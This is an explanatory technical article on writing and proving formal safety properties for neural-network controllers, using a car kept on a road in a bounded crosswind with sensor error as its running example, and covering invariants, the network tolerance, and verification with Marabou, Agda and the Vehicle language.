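# Writing formal safety properties for learned agents under bounded disturbances and sensor error

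## What is a safety property of a learned agent?

A safety property is a claim that a precisely defined bad event, such as a collision, an overdose, or a message arriving at a full buffer, never happens while a system runs. A learned agent is a system that repeatedly reads its sensors and acts on the readings, using a rule learned at least partly from data. The learned part is typically a neural network. A formal safety property of such an agent is a mathematical statement that if outside disturbances and sensor errors stay within stated bounds, the system never enters a state that its designers have ruled out.

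The running example is a car that a neural network steers along a straight road 6 units wide in a crosswind. The wind speed changes by at most 1 from one step to the next, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25. The property to prove is that the car never leaves the road. Boyer, Green and Moore published the problem in 1990 with a conventional program as the controller, the component that turns sensor readings into actions. In *Vehicle* (2025), Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues replaced that program with a neural network and proved the property for their model, which they call a toy.

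### States, runs and two kinds of property

The state of a system is the set of quantities that describe it at one moment. For the car, these are wind speed, position, velocity and the latest sensor reading. Each step turns one state into the next, and a run is the resulting sequence of states. A state predicate is a condition that is true or false of a single state, such as "the position is within 3 units of the centre line". "The car is closer to the centre than it was a step ago" is not a state predicate of the position, because checking it takes two positions. If the modeller leaves the grip of the tyres out of the state, grip cannot appear in the property or its proof.

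In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) distinguished safety properties from liveness properties, which gave "safety" its technical sense. A safety property means that something will not happen, and a liveness property means that something must happen. He was writing about software in which several processes run at once and can interleave their steps in too many orders to test exhaustively. Lamport later traced the pair to partial correctness (if the program stops, its answer is right) and termination (it does stop), which Robert Floyd had used in 1967 for programs that finish. Safety and liveness are more general, so they also suit steering controllers and most multiprocess programs, which are not meant to stop and deliver an answer.

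For the car, "always on the road" is a safety property and "eventually returns to the centre line" is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the difference exact. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such runs; a system has the property when every run it can produce belongs to the set. A property is a safety property if every run outside the set has a finite beginning that is already beyond repair, in that no continuation whatever would bring the run back into the set. A property is a liveness property if no finite beginning is ever beyond repair. A log of twelve steps that ends with the car 3.4 units from the centre line therefore refutes "always on the road" for good. No log refutes "eventually returns to the centre line", however long it is, since the next entry might be the one that records the return. (The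 definition allows any continuation, including one that the car could not physically drive.)

"Returns to the centre line within ten steps" is a safety property, even though it sounds like a demand for progress, because ten steps without returning are enough to show a violation. "Stays on the road until it reaches the exit, and does reach it" combines a safety property with a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of one of each. A car can satisfy a safety property such as "never leaves the road" without doing anything useful, for example by never leaving the garage. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that a real controller would also have to reach waypoints and avoid obstacles.

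The two kinds also call for different proofs. In Lamport's example of a safety proof, one process puts messages into a buffer that holds at most b of them, and another takes them out. The claim is that the number of messages, n, always satisfies 0 ≤ n ≤ b. Lamport checks that the initial state is legitimate and that any single step from a legitimate state leads to a legitimate state. A condition that passes both checks is an invariant. It holds in every state of every run, so the proof does not need to follow any run to its end. The proof also covers every order in which the processes might take turns, even one in which a process never gets a turn. Lamport had to exclude such runs to prove liveness, but the safety proof holds with them included. The order of turns is to his programs roughly what the wind is to the car. The designer does not control it, so the proof must cover it in full.

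### Assumptions and guarantee

A verification problem, as *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) puts it, consists of a system, the environment in which it operates and a specification of what counts as correct. For a physical system the environment needs careful writing out. Let d stand for the disturbance at a step (for the car, the shift in wind speed) and e for the sensor error, which is the reading minus the true value. The general form of the property is then:

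*For every permitted starting state, every number of steps n, and every sequence (d₁, e₁), …, (dₙ, eₙ) in which each |dₜ| ≤ Δ and each |eₜ| ≤ ε, the state after step n satisfies the state predicate.*

The last clause is the guarantee, and everything before it is assumption. Daggitt and colleagues write the car's property in this form in Agda, a language for computer-checked proofs. Their statement covers every finite list of pairs of wind shift and sensor error. If every pair is valid, meaning within the bounds, the car is on the road after the last pair. Finite lists are enough even for a guarantee without a time limit, because every state in an infinite run is the last state of some finite run. This works for safety but not for liveness, for the reason Alpern and Schneider identified.

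The formula depends on a world model that it does not show, namely the equations that determine how the state changes given the controller's action and the disturbance. "The state after step n" is defined only relative to these equations, so the theorem is about them.

A safety guarantee needs assumptions because, for almost any physical system, the unconditional claim is false. In the car model, the car's position changes at each step by its sideways velocity plus the wind speed, and a correction from the controller takes effect one step later. Suppose the car is at rest on the centre line in still air and the wind suddenly shifts by 4. One step later, the car is 4 units from the centre, one unit past the edge. No controller, learned or conventional, can prevent this, because no correction can take effect in time.

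Dropping the bound on sensor error also makes the property impossible to satisfy, though less obviously. Suppose the wind stays within its limit but the sensor reads zero wherever the car is. The controller is a fixed function, so it receives the same input and returns the same correction at every step. If that correction is zero, a single wind shift of 1 that never reverses carries the car 1, 2, 3 and then 4 units from the centre. If the correction is nonzero, it steers the car off the road even in still air. The restriction on starting states is also necessary, because no controller can keep a car on the road if it starts at the edge with a high outward velocity.

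If a disturbance exceeds its bound, the theorem no longer implies anything about whether the car stays on the road. Assumptions can also be too strong. If Δ and ε are both zero, the car never meets wind or a false sensor reading, and a proof for that case would be easy but nearly useless. A strong safety property permits a wide range of disturbances and has a predicate that excludes what people actually fear.

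### Worst case and probability

The word "every" in the general form is literal. If each wind shift were equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, independently of the others, the chance of ten shifts in a row above 0.9 would be 0.05 to the tenth power, or about one in ten trillion. The safety property still covers such a run, and it would be false if even one led off the road. Daggitt and colleagues sometimes call the wind stochastic and sometimes non-deterministic. The second term is better because their theorem doesn't involve probability.

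One advantage is that we need to know only the limits on the disturbances, not how likely they are or whether one gust makes another more likely. The drawback is pessimism, since a design may fail the proof because of a sequence that no driver will ever meet. The property is false even if it fails in only one run in ten trillion.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates three tasks: falsification, which searches for any disturbance that makes the system violate its property; finding the most likely failure; and estimating the probability of failure. The last two need a probabilistic model of the disturbances, but falsification does not. Falsification can disprove a worst-case claim with a single failing run within the bounds. Testing that finds no failure gives some confidence, which grows with more samples, but according to the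 survey, proving that no failures exist might take a prohibitively large or even infinite number of samples.

Probabilistic guarantees are a different kind of statement from absolute ones, and they are attractive where hard bounds are not credible. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), for example, replaces a fixed limit on a perception network's errors with a probability distribution over its outputs for each system state.

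### What changes when the controller is a neural network

So far the controller could have been any function from sensor readings to actions. In the original version of the car problem it was a conventional program, and a person proving things about such a program can examine its internal steps. In his proof, Lamport draws each process as a flowchart and attaches to each arrow an assertion about the buffer that is true whenever execution passes that point. A reader can put into words what the program's variables mean at each arrow.

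A neural network has no such places. It is a function made up of layers of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear operations, and training sets its weights, the numbers it multiplies by. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the networks used in that year's edition of an annual contest for verification tools, which range from about a hundred parameters to 138 million. Size is only part of the difficulty. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* that a network can't be divided into parts that each have a meaning. The equations of the car's motion have variables for velocity and distance, but a number computed halfway through the network doesn't correspond to anything an engineer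 could name and reason about.

Training does not supply the missing assurance either. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) observe in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that a network cannot learn a property from data alone when the property covers inputs that are not in the data. They are discussing a simpler property, but the point applies even more strongly to a claim about every permitted run.

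A safety property should describe the system's state, without reference to the network's inner workings. For example, "the position is within 3 units of the centre line" is a condition on the car. It means the same whether a program, a network or a person steers, and it still applies after the network is retrained, although the proof may not. The network still matters, since a badly trained one would make the claim false. A proof therefore has to establish some fact about the network's outputs for given inputs, and show that this fact is enough to keep the car on the road.

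### The contrast with image robustness

Much of the research on verifying neural networks concerns a different property, local robustness. Take an image x and a classifier f, a network that assigns labels. The classifier is locally robust at x if every image x′ that differs from x by no more than a small amount ε, by some measure of distance, receives the same label:

*‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε implies f(x) = f(x′).*

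Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, say this definition is popular because the alternatives are hard to write down. Nobody has a formula for the set of all images that contain a pedestrian, so it is easier to require that a faint change of pixels not change the answer. They argue that the field remains centred on robustness, and *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) still describes robustness as a frequently studied property in image classification. The competition's list is a little more varied than that suggests, since at least six of its 25 benchmarks test image classifiers and about four come from control problems.

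Safety and robustness have similar logical forms. Both assume a bounded disturbance, and *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* treats the attacker who alters the image as the environment. They differ in their guarantees. Robustness is a relation between the network's outputs, and it holds or fails regardless of what those outputs cause. A classifier that labels a pedestrian as a shadow, and keeps doing so under every small change to the pixels, is robust at that image.

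In the car example, a controller can be robust and still unsafe. For a network with numerical output, Cordeiro and colleagues define robustness as the requirement that a small change in input produce only a small change in output. A controller that returns the same correction whatever the sensor reading meets this requirement at every input and for every ε. But this is the controller from the stuck-sensor example above, and some permitted wind will always push the car off the road. A good controller has to respond when the reading changes, which a strict enough robustness requirement would forbid.

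The definition, as people use it, differs from a safety property in two more ways. First, people usually check it around particular reference images, and *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) objects that this certifies only the neighbourhoods of those images. A safety property covers whatever states the system reaches, including ones that nobody thought to collect. The second difference is time. In Kaulen and colleagues' report, the developers of the tool CORA distinguish open-loop from closed-loop verification. Open-loop verification examines the set of outputs a network gives for a set of inputs. In closed-loop verification, the network controls something and its outputs affect its later inputs, so small errors can add up over many steps. The competition tests the open-loop kind.

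Some open-loop properties, unlike robustness, depend on what the network's inputs and outputs mean in the world. ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field, uses a network that receives five measurements of the relative position and motion of two aircraft and returns one of five pieces of advice. The system's designers required, among other things, that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. This condition constrains only one piece of advice at one moment. Whether the aircraft then miss each other depends on how they move over the following seconds, so proving that they do also requires a model of that motion.

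## How is the property written for a car in a crosswind?

Four equations are enough to model the car's motion. The specification also needs a list of state variables, a starting state, and two conditions that define which disturbances are covered and what "on the road" means. Daggitt and colleagues wrote out the full specification in 2022 and have barely changed it since.

### The state and what the environment does to it

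The model ignores the car's progress along the road. Everything happens on an axis that runs across it, with the centre line at 0 and the edges at 3 and −3. The state consists of four numbers:

- w, the wind speed;
- p, the car's position;
- v, the car's own sideways velocity, which it controls by steering;
- s, the latest sensor reading.

The equations add w and v directly to the position, so both are distances per step. A wind speed of 2 would push a car that was not otherwise moving sideways 2 units in one step. The state includes the sensor reading because the controller compares each new reading with the previous one. All four numbers are zero in the initial state, so the air is still and the car is at rest on the centre line with a correct sensor reading.

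At each step the environment supplies a wind shift d and a sensor error e. Daggitt and colleagues call the pair an observation, a confusing name because the car observes neither number. It receives only the sum of its true position and the error. The pairs come from what the paper calls an oracle, a source of values about which the model makes no further assumptions, not even about how likely they are.

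### One step

Write a prime for the value after the step. The world model is then:

*w′ = w + d*

*p′ = p + v + w′*

*s′ = p′ + e*

*v′ = v + controller(s′, s)*

First the wind shifts. The new wind and the velocity from the previous step then move the car. The sensor reads the new position with error e, and the controller uses the new and previous readings to return a correction to the velocity.

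The second line uses the new wind but the old velocity, so the car responds one step late. Using v′ in that line instead would make the definition circular, because v′ depends on a reading of p′.

In these equations, "controller" stands for any function that takes two numbers and returns one, so the theorem is neither true nor false until someone supplies the function. If the controller always returns zero, the theorem is false, because three wind shifts of 1 carry the car to 1, then 3, then 6.

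The model doesn't limit the wind speed w or the car's velocity v. If the wind shifts by 1 in the same direction a hundred times, its speed reaches 100, and the car has to steer against it at a velocity of about −100. Daggitt and colleagues say they allow this for simplicity. If the car's velocity were limited but the wind speed were not, a long enough series of shifts in one direction would blow any car off the road, and the theorem would be false for every controller.

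### A run worked by hand

A simple controller that keeps the car on the road is controller(x, y) = y − 2x, where x is the new reading and y the previous one. This equals −x − (x − y). The first term steers back by the distance the car appears to be off centre, and the second cancels the movement it appears to have just made.

For example, three wind shifts of 1 and sensor errors of 0.25, −0.25 and 0.25 are all at the limit the theorem allows.

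| Step | d | e | Wind w | Position p | Reading s | Correction | Velocity v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0 | 0 | 0 | | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −1.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 3 | 1.75 | 2 | −3.75 | −5.5 |

In the second step, the wind rises to 2, and the position becomes 1 − 2.5 + 2 = 0.5. The sensor reads 0.25. The controller returns 1.25 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.75, so the velocity goes from −2.5 to −1.75.

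With an exact sensor, the same wind would leave the car at position 1 after every step. The errors do most harm when they alternate, because they then distort the controller's estimate of the car's movement as well as its position. Between the first and second steps, the car moves 0.5 towards the centre, but its readings fall by 1. The controller therefore overestimates how fast the car is returning and reduces its correction, and the next shift carries the car out to 1.75. With this controller, no permitted combination of shifts and errors takes the car beyond 1.75.

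If the wind now holds at 3 and the sensor makes no more errors, the car's next three positions are −0.75, 0.25 and 0. From then on the car stays on the centre line because its velocity of −3 offsets the wind.

### The theorem

An observation is valid if |d| ≤ 1 and |e| ≤ 0.25. The car is on the road if |p| ≤ 3, a condition that treats it as a point without width. The safety property is:

*For every finite list of valid observations, the state that the list produces from the initial state is on the road.*

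In Agda the statement takes one line:

`∀ xs → All ValidObservation xs → OnRoad (finalState xs)`

The symbol ∀ means "for every", xs is the list, and the second arrow means "implies". The function finalState starts from the initial state and applies the four equations once for each entry in the list.

The theorem's conclusion is only about the last state, but the theorem also applies to every shorter list, so the car cannot leave the road at step 40 and return by step 50. The positions 1, 0.5 and 1.75 in the worked run are the final positions for lists of one, two and three entries.

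The theorem holds for lists of any length, so it also covers runs that never end. This is called an infinite-horizon guarantee.

A statement about lists of at most 50 observations would promise much less, because it would allow the car to leave the road at step 51. Most automated tools prove statements of this bounded kind, according to Daggitt (2026), in *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems*. They write out the system's behaviour for n steps and compute which states it can reach, and they slow down rapidly as n grows. An inductive proof, like Lamport's for the buffer, avoids the problem because it examines only the starting state and a single step. The condition it carries from step to step has to be stronger than "on the road", because a car at position 3 that is still moving outwards is on the road now but off it a step later.

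The definition of finalState processes the list from the end, so the first entry is the most recent observation. This order suits the proof, because adding an entry to the front of the list then corresponds to one more step. But it can mislead a reader who wants to replay a list against the car, since the list has to be read backwards.

The Agda version also uses rational numbers (fractions) throughout because, as Daggitt and colleagues explained in 2026, Agda's standard library has no standard representation of the real numbers. In the same paper, they also proved the theorem in three proof systems that do support reals, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, so the result doesn't depend on one system's arithmetic.

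### What the 1 measures

The English statement of the theorem in the 2022 and 2025 papers allows the wind to shift by at most 1 "per unit time". *Exporting to Agda*, a tutorial for Vehicle, the specification language that Daggitt and colleagues developed, gives the limit as "1 m/s", with no time period. A reader could easily take this to mean that the wind speed never differs from its starting value by more than 1 m/s, but ten valid observations can raise it from 0 to 10.

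The missing period matters when somebody applies the specification to a physical car. If a unit is a metre and a step lasts one second, the bound allows the wind to change by 1 m/s every second. If the controller instead runs ten times a second, one metre per step is 10 m/s, so the same formula allows the wind to change by 10 m/s every tenth of a second, which is a hundred times as fast. The sensor bound of 0.25 doesn't depend on the period, because it is a length.

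### The problem of 1990

The car example predates the neural network controller. *The Use of a Formal Simulator to Verify a Simple Real Time Control Program* (Boyer, Green and Moore, 1990) describes an "initial and elementary investigation" into verifying programs that interact with an environment. Boyer, Green and Moore wrote a mathematical function that models the program and the crosswind together, and a computer proved two theorems about it. The first is that the simulated vehicle never gets more than three units away from its course. The second is that the vehicle returns to its course if the wind stays steady for at least four sampling intervals, or steps.

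Imandra, which has an automated reasoning system of the same name, has published a reconstruction that shows how the original works. The wind and the position follow the first two equations above, but all quantities are whole numbers and the wind shift is always −1, 0 or 1. There is no sensor error. The controller receives only the signs of the new and previous positions, which indicate the car's side of the centre line but not its distance from it. As in the later versions, wind and velocity can grow without limit.

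They can do so without spoiling the proof because the position depends only on their sum. A car in a wind of 1,000 with a velocity of −1,001 moves exactly like one in still air with a velocity of −1. The reconstruction therefore describes the situation by two numbers, the position p and the sum w + v, and lists thirteen pairs as "good":

| Position p | Permitted values of w + v |
|---|---|
| −3 | 1 |
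| −2 | 1, 2 |
| −1 | 2, 3 |
| 0 | −1, 0, 1 |
| 1 | −3, −2 |
| 2 | −2, −1 |
| 3 | −1 |

At the edges, the table allows only movement back towards the centre. Being in the table is an invariant, because the initial state is in it and Imandra proves that each of the three possible wind shifts takes any state in the table to another state in the table. Thirteen pairs and three shifts give 39 cases. By induction, the state stays in the table for wind histories of any length. No position in the table lies beyond 3, so the first theorem follows.

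A reader can check the cases by hand using the correction 2·sgn(p) − 3·sgn(p′), where sgn is 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. This rule fits the table. For example, from position 3 with w + v = −1, a shift of 1 leaves the car at 3 with a sum of −1, a shift of 0 brings it to 2 with a sum of −2, and a shift of −1 brings it to 1 with a sum of −3.

Under this rule, three wind shifts of 1 move the car to 1, 0 and 2. If the wind then holds steady, the car moves to 1, −1, 2 and 0, so it uses all four steady intervals that the second theorem requires. As expected, the controller that receives only signs steers more coarsely than y − 2x.

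Imandra also tested a deliberately flawed controller. The prover rejected the first theorem for this controller and returned a counterexample of three wind shifts of 1. The same wind is also a counterexample for the car that never steers.

The second theorem is also a safety property because it has a deadline, like "returns to the centre line within ten steps". Daggitt and colleagues carried over only the first theorem. The second could not hold in its original form under their sensor error. If the wind is steady and the sensor always reads 0.25 too high, the controller y − 2x brings the car to rest at −0.25. The sensor reads zero there, so the controller never corrects the car's position.

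### Who added the sensor error?

In 2022 and 2025, Daggitt and colleagues described their problem as a modified version of the 1990 one. In their 2026 paper, however, they credited Boyer, Green and Moore with the whole theorem, including the sensor bound of 0.25. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the abstract of the 1990 paper does not mention sensor error and Imandra's reconstruction does not include it.

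A short calculation with the reconstruction supports the same conclusion. The car starts at rest on the centre line in still air. If the wind shifts by 1, the car moves to position 1, where the table requires w + v to be −2 or −3. The wind contributes 1, so the controller must have changed the velocity by −3 or −4. It based this change on two signs, zero for the old position and plus for the new one.

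Now suppose the wind stays still and the sensor reads 0.25 too high. The car is still at 0, but the controller receives the same two signs and so makes the same correction of −3 or −4. If the wind shifts by −1 at the next step, the car lands at −4 or −5, well off the road. The theorem with the sensor bound is therefore false for any controller of this kind that satisfies the table. It could hold if the sensor rounded to the nearest whole number, but then an error of 0.25 would never matter and there would be no reason to include it.

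Besides changing the controller, the 2022 version allowed fractional wind shifts, gave the controller actual readings instead of signs, and allowed those readings to be wrong. The network has three densely connected layers and more than 20,000 nodes, whereas earlier proofs of this type in Coq (now Rocq) had dealt with networks of 10 or 20 nodes. Daggitt and colleagues admit that a network of this size is "complete overkill" for such an easy problem, which they chose to demonstrate their tools.

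With fractions instead of whole numbers, the car can be in infinitely many positions, so the proof has to use inequalities instead of a table of good states. One of them concerns only the network, whose output must differ from y − 2x by less than 1.25 as long as both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25.

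## What must the network do for the property to hold?

The inequality for the network, with x as the new sensor reading and y as the previous one, both between −3.25 and 3.25, is

*|controller(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25*

This inequality is the network property. It involves only a single call to the network, and wind, velocity and the edges of the road do not appear in it, so a tool with no model of the car can check it. Daggitt and colleagues state the inequality in their papers, and their accompanying code contains the full proof that it suffices. A few lines of algebra derive it from the model's four equations and show where both numbers come from.

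### From the road to the network

Besides the car's position, the inductive proof has to keep track of where the car is heading. Let

*q = p + v + w.*

Here q is the position the car will reach at the next step if the wind does not shift. If the wind shifts by d, the car reaches q + d instead. Since d can be anything from −1 to 1, the car is certain to be on the road at the next step exactly when q is between −2 and 2, so the controller must keep q in that range.

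After the step, the new value is q′ = p′ + v′ + w′. The new velocity v′ is v + controller(s′, s), and the position equation p′ = p + v + w′ gives v + w′ = p′ − p. Therefore

*q′ = 2p′ − p + controller(s′, s).*

Wind and velocity have cancelled out. The reason for the control law also follows from the equation. A controller that knew both positions exactly could make q′ zero by returning p − 2p′, which equals y − 2x when the readings are exact. The law therefore always steers for the centre line at the next step.

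The real controller has only readings. Let e′ be the error in the new reading and e the error in the previous one, so that p′ = s′ − e′ and p = s − e. Substituting these gives

*q′ = [controller(s′, s) + 2s′ − s] − 2e′ + e.*

The network property limits the bracket to less than 1.25, and the sensor errors add at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75. So q′ is less than 2 in size, and a wind shift of 1 leaves the car within 3 units of the centre line.

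In the run worked by hand earlier, q is −0.5, 0.75 and −0.75 after the three steps. The controller was exactly y − 2x, so the bracket was zero and these values come from the sensor errors alone.

The invariant that the proof carries from step to step has three parts:

- the car is on the road, |p| ≤ 3;
- the latest reading is nearly right, |s − p| ≤ 0.25;
- the car is heading for a point at most 2 units from the centre line, |q| ≤ 2.

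All four state variables are zero at the start, so the invariant holds there. Suppose it holds before some step. The new position is q + d, which is at most 2 + 1 = 3 in size. The theorem assumes that the new reading is off by at most 0.25. Both readings are therefore within 3.25, so the network property applies, and the calculation above gives |q′| < 2. The invariant therefore holds after the step and, by induction, after every step.

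The invariant needs the condition on the latest reading, even though the theorem already assumes a good sensor, because the controller uses this reading again at the next step. Without the condition, the invariant would allow a state in which the stored reading is 50, and the network property does not cover a reading of 50.

The 1990 proof relied on the same quantity. In Imandra's table of good states, the two numbers in each pair add up to q, which lies between −2 and 2 for all thirteen pairs.

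The network property also rules out any controller that returns the same correction for all readings. If the new reading is 3.25 and the previous one is −3.25, the correction must be within 1.25 of −9.75. If the two readings are swapped, it must be within 1.25 of 9.75, and no constant correction satisfies both conditions.

### A budget of three units

The same derivation works for other roads, winds and sensors. Let R be the distance from the centre line to the edge. To survive a wind shift of Δ, the car needs |q| ≤ R − Δ. If the network stays within K of y − 2x, the controller guarantees |q| ≤ K + 3ε. The proof therefore succeeds if the network's tolerance is

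*K = R − Δ − 3ε,*

and the network has to meet it for all readings within R + ε. For the car this gives 3 − 1 − 0.75 = 1.25.

The formula divides up the 3 units of road on either side of the car. The wind can use up 1 and sensor error 0.75, which leaves 1.25 for the network's deviation from the ideal law.

Sensor error counts three times because the law y − 2x uses the new reading x twice and the previous reading y once. The total is largest when the two errors have opposite signs, as in the run worked by hand. A constant error e would partly cancel, since −2e + e = −e, and would contribute at most ε. The theorem allows both cases, so the budget must cover the worse one.

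A small increase in sensor error therefore greatly reduces the network's tolerance. If ε rises from 0.25 to 0.5, the tolerance falls from 1.25 to 0.5. It reaches zero when ε is two thirds, and beyond that point some permitted run leaves the road even when the controller follows y − 2x exactly. This doesn't show that every other controller would fail too, because the formula only covers deviations from this one law.

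For the given road, wind and sensor, 1.25 is the largest tolerance that works. The controller y − 2x + 1.3 deviates by slightly more than that. If the sensor errors are 0.25 and then −0.25, and the wind stays still for two steps and then shifts by 1, the car's positions are 0, 0.8 and 3.05, and it leaves the road at the third step.

However, a particular network can break the network property and still be safe. Consider a controller that returns exactly y − 2x when both readings are between −2 and 2, and zero otherwise. Under the exact law the car never goes beyond 1.75, so its readings never go beyond 2 and the controller always returns y − 2x. This keeps the car on the road, but the controller fails the network property at x = 3 and y = 0, where the correction should be about −6. A failed check means that this proof doesn't work, but it doesn't show that the car can leave the road. To show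 that, somebody has to find a permitted run that takes it off.

The car as it stands doesn't need a network, because the designers could install the safe controller y − 2x instead. A network becomes useful when the controller has other goals, and K limits how far its output can depart from y − 2x to pursue them. For example, the controller y − 2x + 1 has the network property. In a steady wind with exact readings, it brings the car to rest 1 unit to one side of the centre line, which might take it around a pothole. Daggitt and colleagues consider it one of the main challenges for the field to build systems in which the safety-critical part is provable while the network remains free to optimise everything else.

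### Two proofs instead of one

So far we have shown that *any* function with the network property keeps the car on the road, whether the function is a network, a formula or a table of numbers. We still have to show that the network in the car has this property.

In their 2026 paper, Daggitt and colleagues write this division in general form. A network N runs inside conventional software S, which acts in a world W, so the whole system is W(S(N)). Let Φ be the system property and ψ the network property. To prove Φ(W(S(N))), it is enough to prove

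*ψ(N), and, for every function f, ψ(f) ⇒ Φ(W(S(f))).*

For the car, ψ is the inequality with 1.25 in it and Φ is "never leaves the road".

The division saves work when the designers retrain the network. The statement about every function f does not mention N, so its proof still holds, and they only need to check ψ(N) again. If they change the wind model, they need a new proof about the system, but they don't have to verify the network again as long as the old ψ still suffices.

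It also lets us use a suitable tool for each half. The statement about every f needs induction over runs of any length, and interactive theorem provers such as Agda and Rocq are good at this. A person supplies the ideas of the proof and the computer checks each step. But these programs work poorly on large networks. According to Daggitt and colleagues, the largest network verified entirely inside a theorem prover by 2025 had a few hundred neurons. Another obstacle is that earlier formalisations in theorem provers supported three operators, whereas in 2026 they counted about 3,500 in PyTorch, a standard software library for building networks.

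Specialised solvers can check ψ(N) without human help, and by 2025 they could handle some properties of networks with millions of neurons. Daggitt and colleagues use one called Marabou. Solvers of this type treat the network as a list of constraints that connect its inputs to its outputs. Most of these constraints are linear, except those from the network's nonlinear operations, such as one that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The constraint is linear within each branch of such an operation, so the solver can split the problem into cases and discard the impossible ones until it finds a solution or has excluded every case.

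Not every solver can check the car's property. In 2022, Daggitt and colleagues explained that solvers based on interval arithmetic or abstract interpretation, which track ranges of values through the network, could only relate a region of inputs to a region of outputs. They could show, for example, that all corrections lie between −11 and 11. But the permitted correction depends on the readings, so the car's property is an inequality involving both the inputs and the output. This was one reason for choosing Marabou. Marabou is also complete, which means it can in principle find a counterexample if the property is false, whereas a failed proof by an incomplete solver leaves the question undecided.

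Samuel Teuber and colleagues had already divided proofs in this way, using one tool for the network and another for the system. But according to Daggitt and colleagues, Teuber's group combined the two results by hand, so no computer checked that both tools used the same ψ.

### The embedding gap

The two halves may not match because they may put the same reading on different scales. Networks train best on inputs in a standard range, so designers usually rescale the inputs first. In the 2025 version of the car, the software converts each reading x to (x + 4)/8 before passing it to the network, so readings from −4 to 4 become inputs from 0 to 1. The network's output needs no conversion.

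The proof about the car is in units of distance, but Marabou works with the network's own inputs and outputs. Call the scaled readings x₀ and x₁ and the output y₀. The limits on the readings become

*(−3.25 + 4)/8 = 0.09375 and (3.25 + 4)/8 = 0.90625.*

To convert the inequality, solve for the original readings, which gives x = 8x₀ − 4 and y = 8x₁ − 4. Then

*y₀ + 2x − y = y₀ + 2(8x₀ − 4) − (8x₁ − 4) = 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ − 4.*

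The solver searches for violations, so it needs the negation of the property. The property fails if this expression is at most −1.25 or at least 1.25. Adding 4 to both sides produces the two queries that Daggitt and colleagues print:

- Are there x₀ and x₁ between 0.09375 and 0.90625 with 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ ≤ 2.75?
- Are there x₀ and x₁ in the same range with 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ ≥ 5.25?

The second is written with all its signs reversed, as −16x₀ + 8x₁ − y₀ ≤ −5.25. If Marabou proves that neither query has a solution, the network has the property.

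The queries may also explain why the network property uses a strict "<". The proof about the car would work equally well with "≤", but the queries negate the property, and negating "<" gives the non-strict "≥". According to a footnote in the 2026 paper, Marabou has limitations with strict inequalities.

Both queries are necessary. In their 2025 paper, Daggitt and colleagues' English description of the property requires the correction plus twice the current reading minus the previous one to be less than 1.25. This omits the absolute value, so it covers only one side. A controller that always returned −1,000 would satisfy this description and immediately send the car off the road. The formal version places the absolute value correctly.

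A reader can't tell from 2.75 and 5.25 alone that they describe a car on a road 6 units wide. If someone made a mistake in the conversion, Marabou could still return a correct answer, but for the wrong property. A careful person can check the algebra for two inputs, but the same conversion may involve tens of thousands of inputs for a network that takes an image.

Daggitt and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect the statement that any suitable controller keeps the car on the road with the solver's result about the scaled numbers. They fill the gap with an additional lemma, which states that a network with the scaled property, together with its conversions, is a suitable controller. Solvers are poorly suited to proving this lemma because the conversions can contain arbitrary computation. Theorem provers aren't much better, since a person would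 have to write out the scaled property by hand. They say the usual practice is to write the specification three times, for training, for the solver and for the theorem prover, and to judge informally that the versions agree.

### One specification for three kinds of tool

Vehicle is meant to close this gap. The user writes the network property once, in ordinary units, together with the conversion. The central line for the car is

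`safe = forall x . safeInput x => safeOutput x`

where x is the pair of readings, safeInput says that both are within 3.25, and safeOutput is the inequality with 1.25. The specification declares only the network's type, two numbers in and one out. The file that contains the actual network comes in when the user runs the compiler, which translates the specification into three forms.

The solver form consists of the two queries above. The compiler eliminates x and y by the same kind of substitution as in the worked conversion. If Marabou finds a violation, Vehicle converts it back into a form an engineer can use. For example, suppose Marabou returned x₀ = 0.65625, x₁ = 0.5 and y₀ = −0.5. In the original units, the car's sensor reads 1.25 after reading 0, and the network returns −0.5, although the property requires a correction between −3.75 and −1.25.

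Vehicle is still limited by what the solver can handle. Marabou accepts only linear constraints, so Vehicle's compiler rejects a specification that multiplies the correction by a reading. The compiler also rejects statements that mix "for every" and "there is", such as "for every first reading there is a second reading for which the correction is zero". In both cases it reports which part of the specification caused the problem.

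For training, the compiler turns the property into a loss function, a number that training tries to reduce. A true-or-false statement gives a training algorithm no direction in which to improve, so Vehicle uses a differentiable logic, in which statements have degrees of falsehood. In Daggitt's example, 0 stands for true and 1 for false. If statements A and B have values a and b, "A or B" has the value ab, which is zero when either statement is true, and "A and B" has the value a + b − ab, which is zero only when both are. Training draws readings from the permitted range, measures how far the network is from satisfying the property there, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

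A small loss doesn't prove that the property holds. Daggitt and colleagues say that this kind of training doesn't guarantee the property, and that how to guarantee it is an open problem. The solver therefore still has to check the trained network.

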